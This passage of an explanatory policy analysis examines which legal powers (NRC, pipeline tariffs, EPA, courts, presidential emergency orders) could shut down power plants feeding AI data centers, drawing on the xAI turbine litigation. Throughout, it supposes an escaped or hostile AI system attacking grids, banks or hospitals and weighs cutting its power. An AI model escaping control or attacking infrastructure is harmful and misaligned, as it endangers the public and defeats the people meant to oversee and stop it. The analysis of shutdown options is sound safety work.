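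The NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987. On March 24 it received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty. On March 31, after an initial investigation, it gave the owner 36 hours to shut down the one reactor that was running. The plant stayed closed for two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

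If an AI system broke into a reactor's controls, NRC could easily justify a similar order. It would have much more trouble justifying one if the system were attacking banks from the data center next door. "Interest" is a broad word, but NRC's job is nuclear safety and security, and the plant's owner could argue that the order went beyond that job.

NRC has a broader power if Congress declares a war or national emergency. A declaration by the president is not enough. The U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* then lets NRC suspend any reactor license if it judges this necessary to "the common defense and security." NRC could plausibly use this against an AI system that posed no danger to the reactor. Congress can act quickly (it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor), but an AI emergency might be much less obvious. The same section lets NRC order a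 plant to operate, so the government could also use it to keep the power on.

### Gas suppliers and pipeline operators

Many gas plants depend on a single pipeline, and the pipeline company could close the valve on a plant's branch line within minutes. Gas already in the pipe might keep the turbines running a little longer, and some plants store diesel as a second fuel. A company that only sells the gas has less control, because the plant may be able to buy from someone else.

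The pipeline company's rights come from its service contract and, on interstate pipelines, from a tariff that FERC has accepted. These typically let the company interrupt service for safety, maintenance or lack of capacity, but probably don't let it cut off a paying customer because of how somebody uses the electricity.

Regulators can also decide who gets gas in a shortage. During the February 2021 winter storm, the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates gas in the state, told suppliers to put homes and hospitals first, then the power plants that served them. Under a similar order, a plant that supplied only a data center would probably rank lower, and its gas supplier might have to stop deliveries, but only because of the shortage.

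### Air permits and the xAI turbines

The Clean Air Act requires large power plants to have air permits. State or local agencies usually issue them, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees the system. The EPA can order a company to comply, impose penalties or ask a court for an injunction.

The Act also gives EPA emergency power over pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment." EPA used it in May 2021 to order the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands to pause operations for 60 days, after oil from its flare had fallen on nearby homes. An agency worried about an AI system might enforce a real pollution violation more strictly, but it would have no violation to enforce if the plant complied with its permit.

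Ordinary enforcement can be very slow, as shown by the dispute over xAI's gas turbines, which began with its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous timeline of the dispute, records that Shelby County's air pollution board voted 6–1 in December 2025 to dismiss an appeal by the civil rights organization NAACP and another group. The board considered the appeal moot, with nothing left to decide.

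By then xAI was running more turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. The computers are in Tennessee, but Mississippi's regulators are responsible for the turbines' air permits. Mississippi requires no permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year, and its environmental agency decided that these turbines didn't need one. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that xAI began with 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and later had 57.

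The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, when it counted 27 turbines. In May it asked the judge to shut the turbines down until xAI had permits and pollution controls. It argued that there was "nothing 'mobile'" about machines that each weighed 200,000 pounds and were over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

The federal government sided with xAI. In June the US Department of Justice, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), accused the NAACP of threatening national security by "seeking to shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations. EPA, which could have acted against the turbines itself, backed the motion in July, as Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*.

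The Justice Department argued that it could end the suit even if the NAACP objected. In October the judge ruled that it couldn't, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

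The case was more than six months old by then, and there was no sign that the court had ordered any turbine to stop. The court had postponed an August hearing on the NAACP's request, and xAI had agreed with the state to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027, according to the investor site Webull. Their permanent replacement already has an air permit and should be finished in early 2027, DeSoto County News reported. If the case is still open when the replacement is finished, the NAACP could win without interrupting the data center's power supply.

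Fines may not have much effect either. The NAACP asked for penalties of $124,426 per day of violation, which over a year would come to:

$124,426 × 365 ≈ $45.4 million

That is only slightly more than Anthropic's reported fees for a single day of computing at the two Colossus sites.

### The courts

A judge can order a shutdown only after somebody brings a legal claim. The Clean Air Act lets citizens enforce it, so the NAACP could sue without the government's consent. To stop a plant before trial, the plaintiff generally has to show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest, and Earthjustice (2026) argued both points in its brief against xAI.

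Courts can move much faster than this one has. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing from the other side. The order can last up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. But a higher court may intervene. In July 2020 a federal judge gave the owner of the Dakota Access oil pipeline 30 days to shut it down because the government had not done a full environmental review, but an appeals court blocked the shutdown.

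Even without alleging pollution, a state attorney general might argue that a dangerous AI system was a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the public. It is unclear whether a judge would accept this, particularly on a few hours' evidence. A judge who did could order the data center's owner to shut off everything, including the backup generators.

### The president's emergency powers

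Section 215A of the Federal Power Act seems better suited to dealing with a hostile AI system than the Energy Department's section 202(c) orders, which are for supplying electricity. If the president declares a "grid security emergency," such as a cyberattack that threatens the grid, the energy secretary can order the owners, operators and users of important grid equipment to take protective measures. The secretary can do this without notice, and each order lasts up to 15 days. No president appears to have declared such an emergency.

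If an AI system attacked the grid from a data center, the secretary could plausibly order the adjacent plant to stop supplying the data center. Lawyers might dispute whether an AI system can commit the "malicious act" that the definition requires. The order would also have to protect the grid, so it probably couldn't be used against a system that attacked hospitals but not the grid. The section probably doesn't cover off-grid plants.

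A president who acts without a statute is on weak legal ground. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure less than two months later. But the government held the mills for most of that time. A legally doubtful order to a power plant might also stop the power for long enough to matter, if the owner obeyed it.

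So far, the federal government has used energy emergencies mainly to keep power plants running. In the xAI case, the Justice Department cited the president's 2025 energy emergency declaration as a reason to drop the suit.

### Which powers could apply to an AI system

Legislators wrote most of these powers to deal with unsafe plants, pollution or shortages. The table covers the case of an AI system that endangers people but not the power plant or the grid. The last column is inference, because no agency or court seems to have decided such a case.

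| Who | How fast | Could the AI system's behavior be the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant operators, with the owner's approval | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but the data center might sue for breach of contract |
| Data center owner | Minutes | Yes |
| NRC | About a week at Peach Bottom; possibly hours | Doubtful, unless Congress has declared a war or emergency |
| Pipeline company | Minutes, once it decides | Only if its contract or tariff allows it |
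| EPA or state air agency | Days in an emergency; otherwise months or years | No |
| Courts | Hours to years | Perhaps, on a claim such as public nuisance |
| President and energy secretary | Hours to days | Probably not, unless the system also threatens the grid |

### Whether a dedicated plant is easier to shut down

Most of the public powers act on the plant, so it matters who else relies on it. Gruetzemacher argues that officials should restrict or shut down infrastructure only when the damage from an AI incident would exceed the approximate harm of the shutdown itself. He also expects leaders to be more willing to authorize a shutdown if they know its harm will be manageable.

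He doesn't discuss co-location, but his reasoning suggests that a dedicated plant could make a shutdown easier to authorize. Stopping a gas plant that supplies only one data center wouldn't black out any homes or hospitals.

Suppose an AI incident would cause $10 billion in damage, and a one-day shutdown would prevent all of it. If the only cost were $41 million in lost computing fees, the shutdown would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning was correct exceeded:

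$41 million ÷ $10 billion ≈ 0.4%

If the shutdown also caused a blackout that cost other people $1 billion, that chance would have to exceed about 10%. The figures for the damage and the blackout are invented, but they show why an official might act on much weaker evidence when nobody else needs the plant.

The advantage would matter most early in an incident. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which an escaped system still depends on computers that people can identify. He classes measures against a single facility as the mildest, and thinks an incident that requires more will probably involve many sites rather than two or three. He also recommends that every large power plant keep a physical shutdown control that nobody can bypass by hacking, with two people required to authorize a restart. At a dedicated plant, staff could use such a control without cutting off anyone else.

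The argument fails when the plant also serves the public. Under the original arrangement at Susquehanna, stopping the data center this way would have meant shutting down reactors that mostly served other customers. The NRC did close Peach Bottom, which also supplied the public, but the danger there came from how the plant was run. Some dedicated plants may start serving the public later, as Meta's plant in El Paso probably will after five years.

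Shutting down a dedicated plant cuts off nobody but the data center, but this is an advantage only over sites where stopping the data center means stopping a plant that others need. With ordinary grid supply, opening the data center's service breakers usually cuts off nobody else either.

A shutdown could also harm people who rely on the data center's computing. In the xAI case, the military's chief AI officer told the court that Grok, xAI's model, had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and that limits on its energy supply would severely affect military tools. An official who believed this might hesitate to stop the turbines even if no home would lose power.
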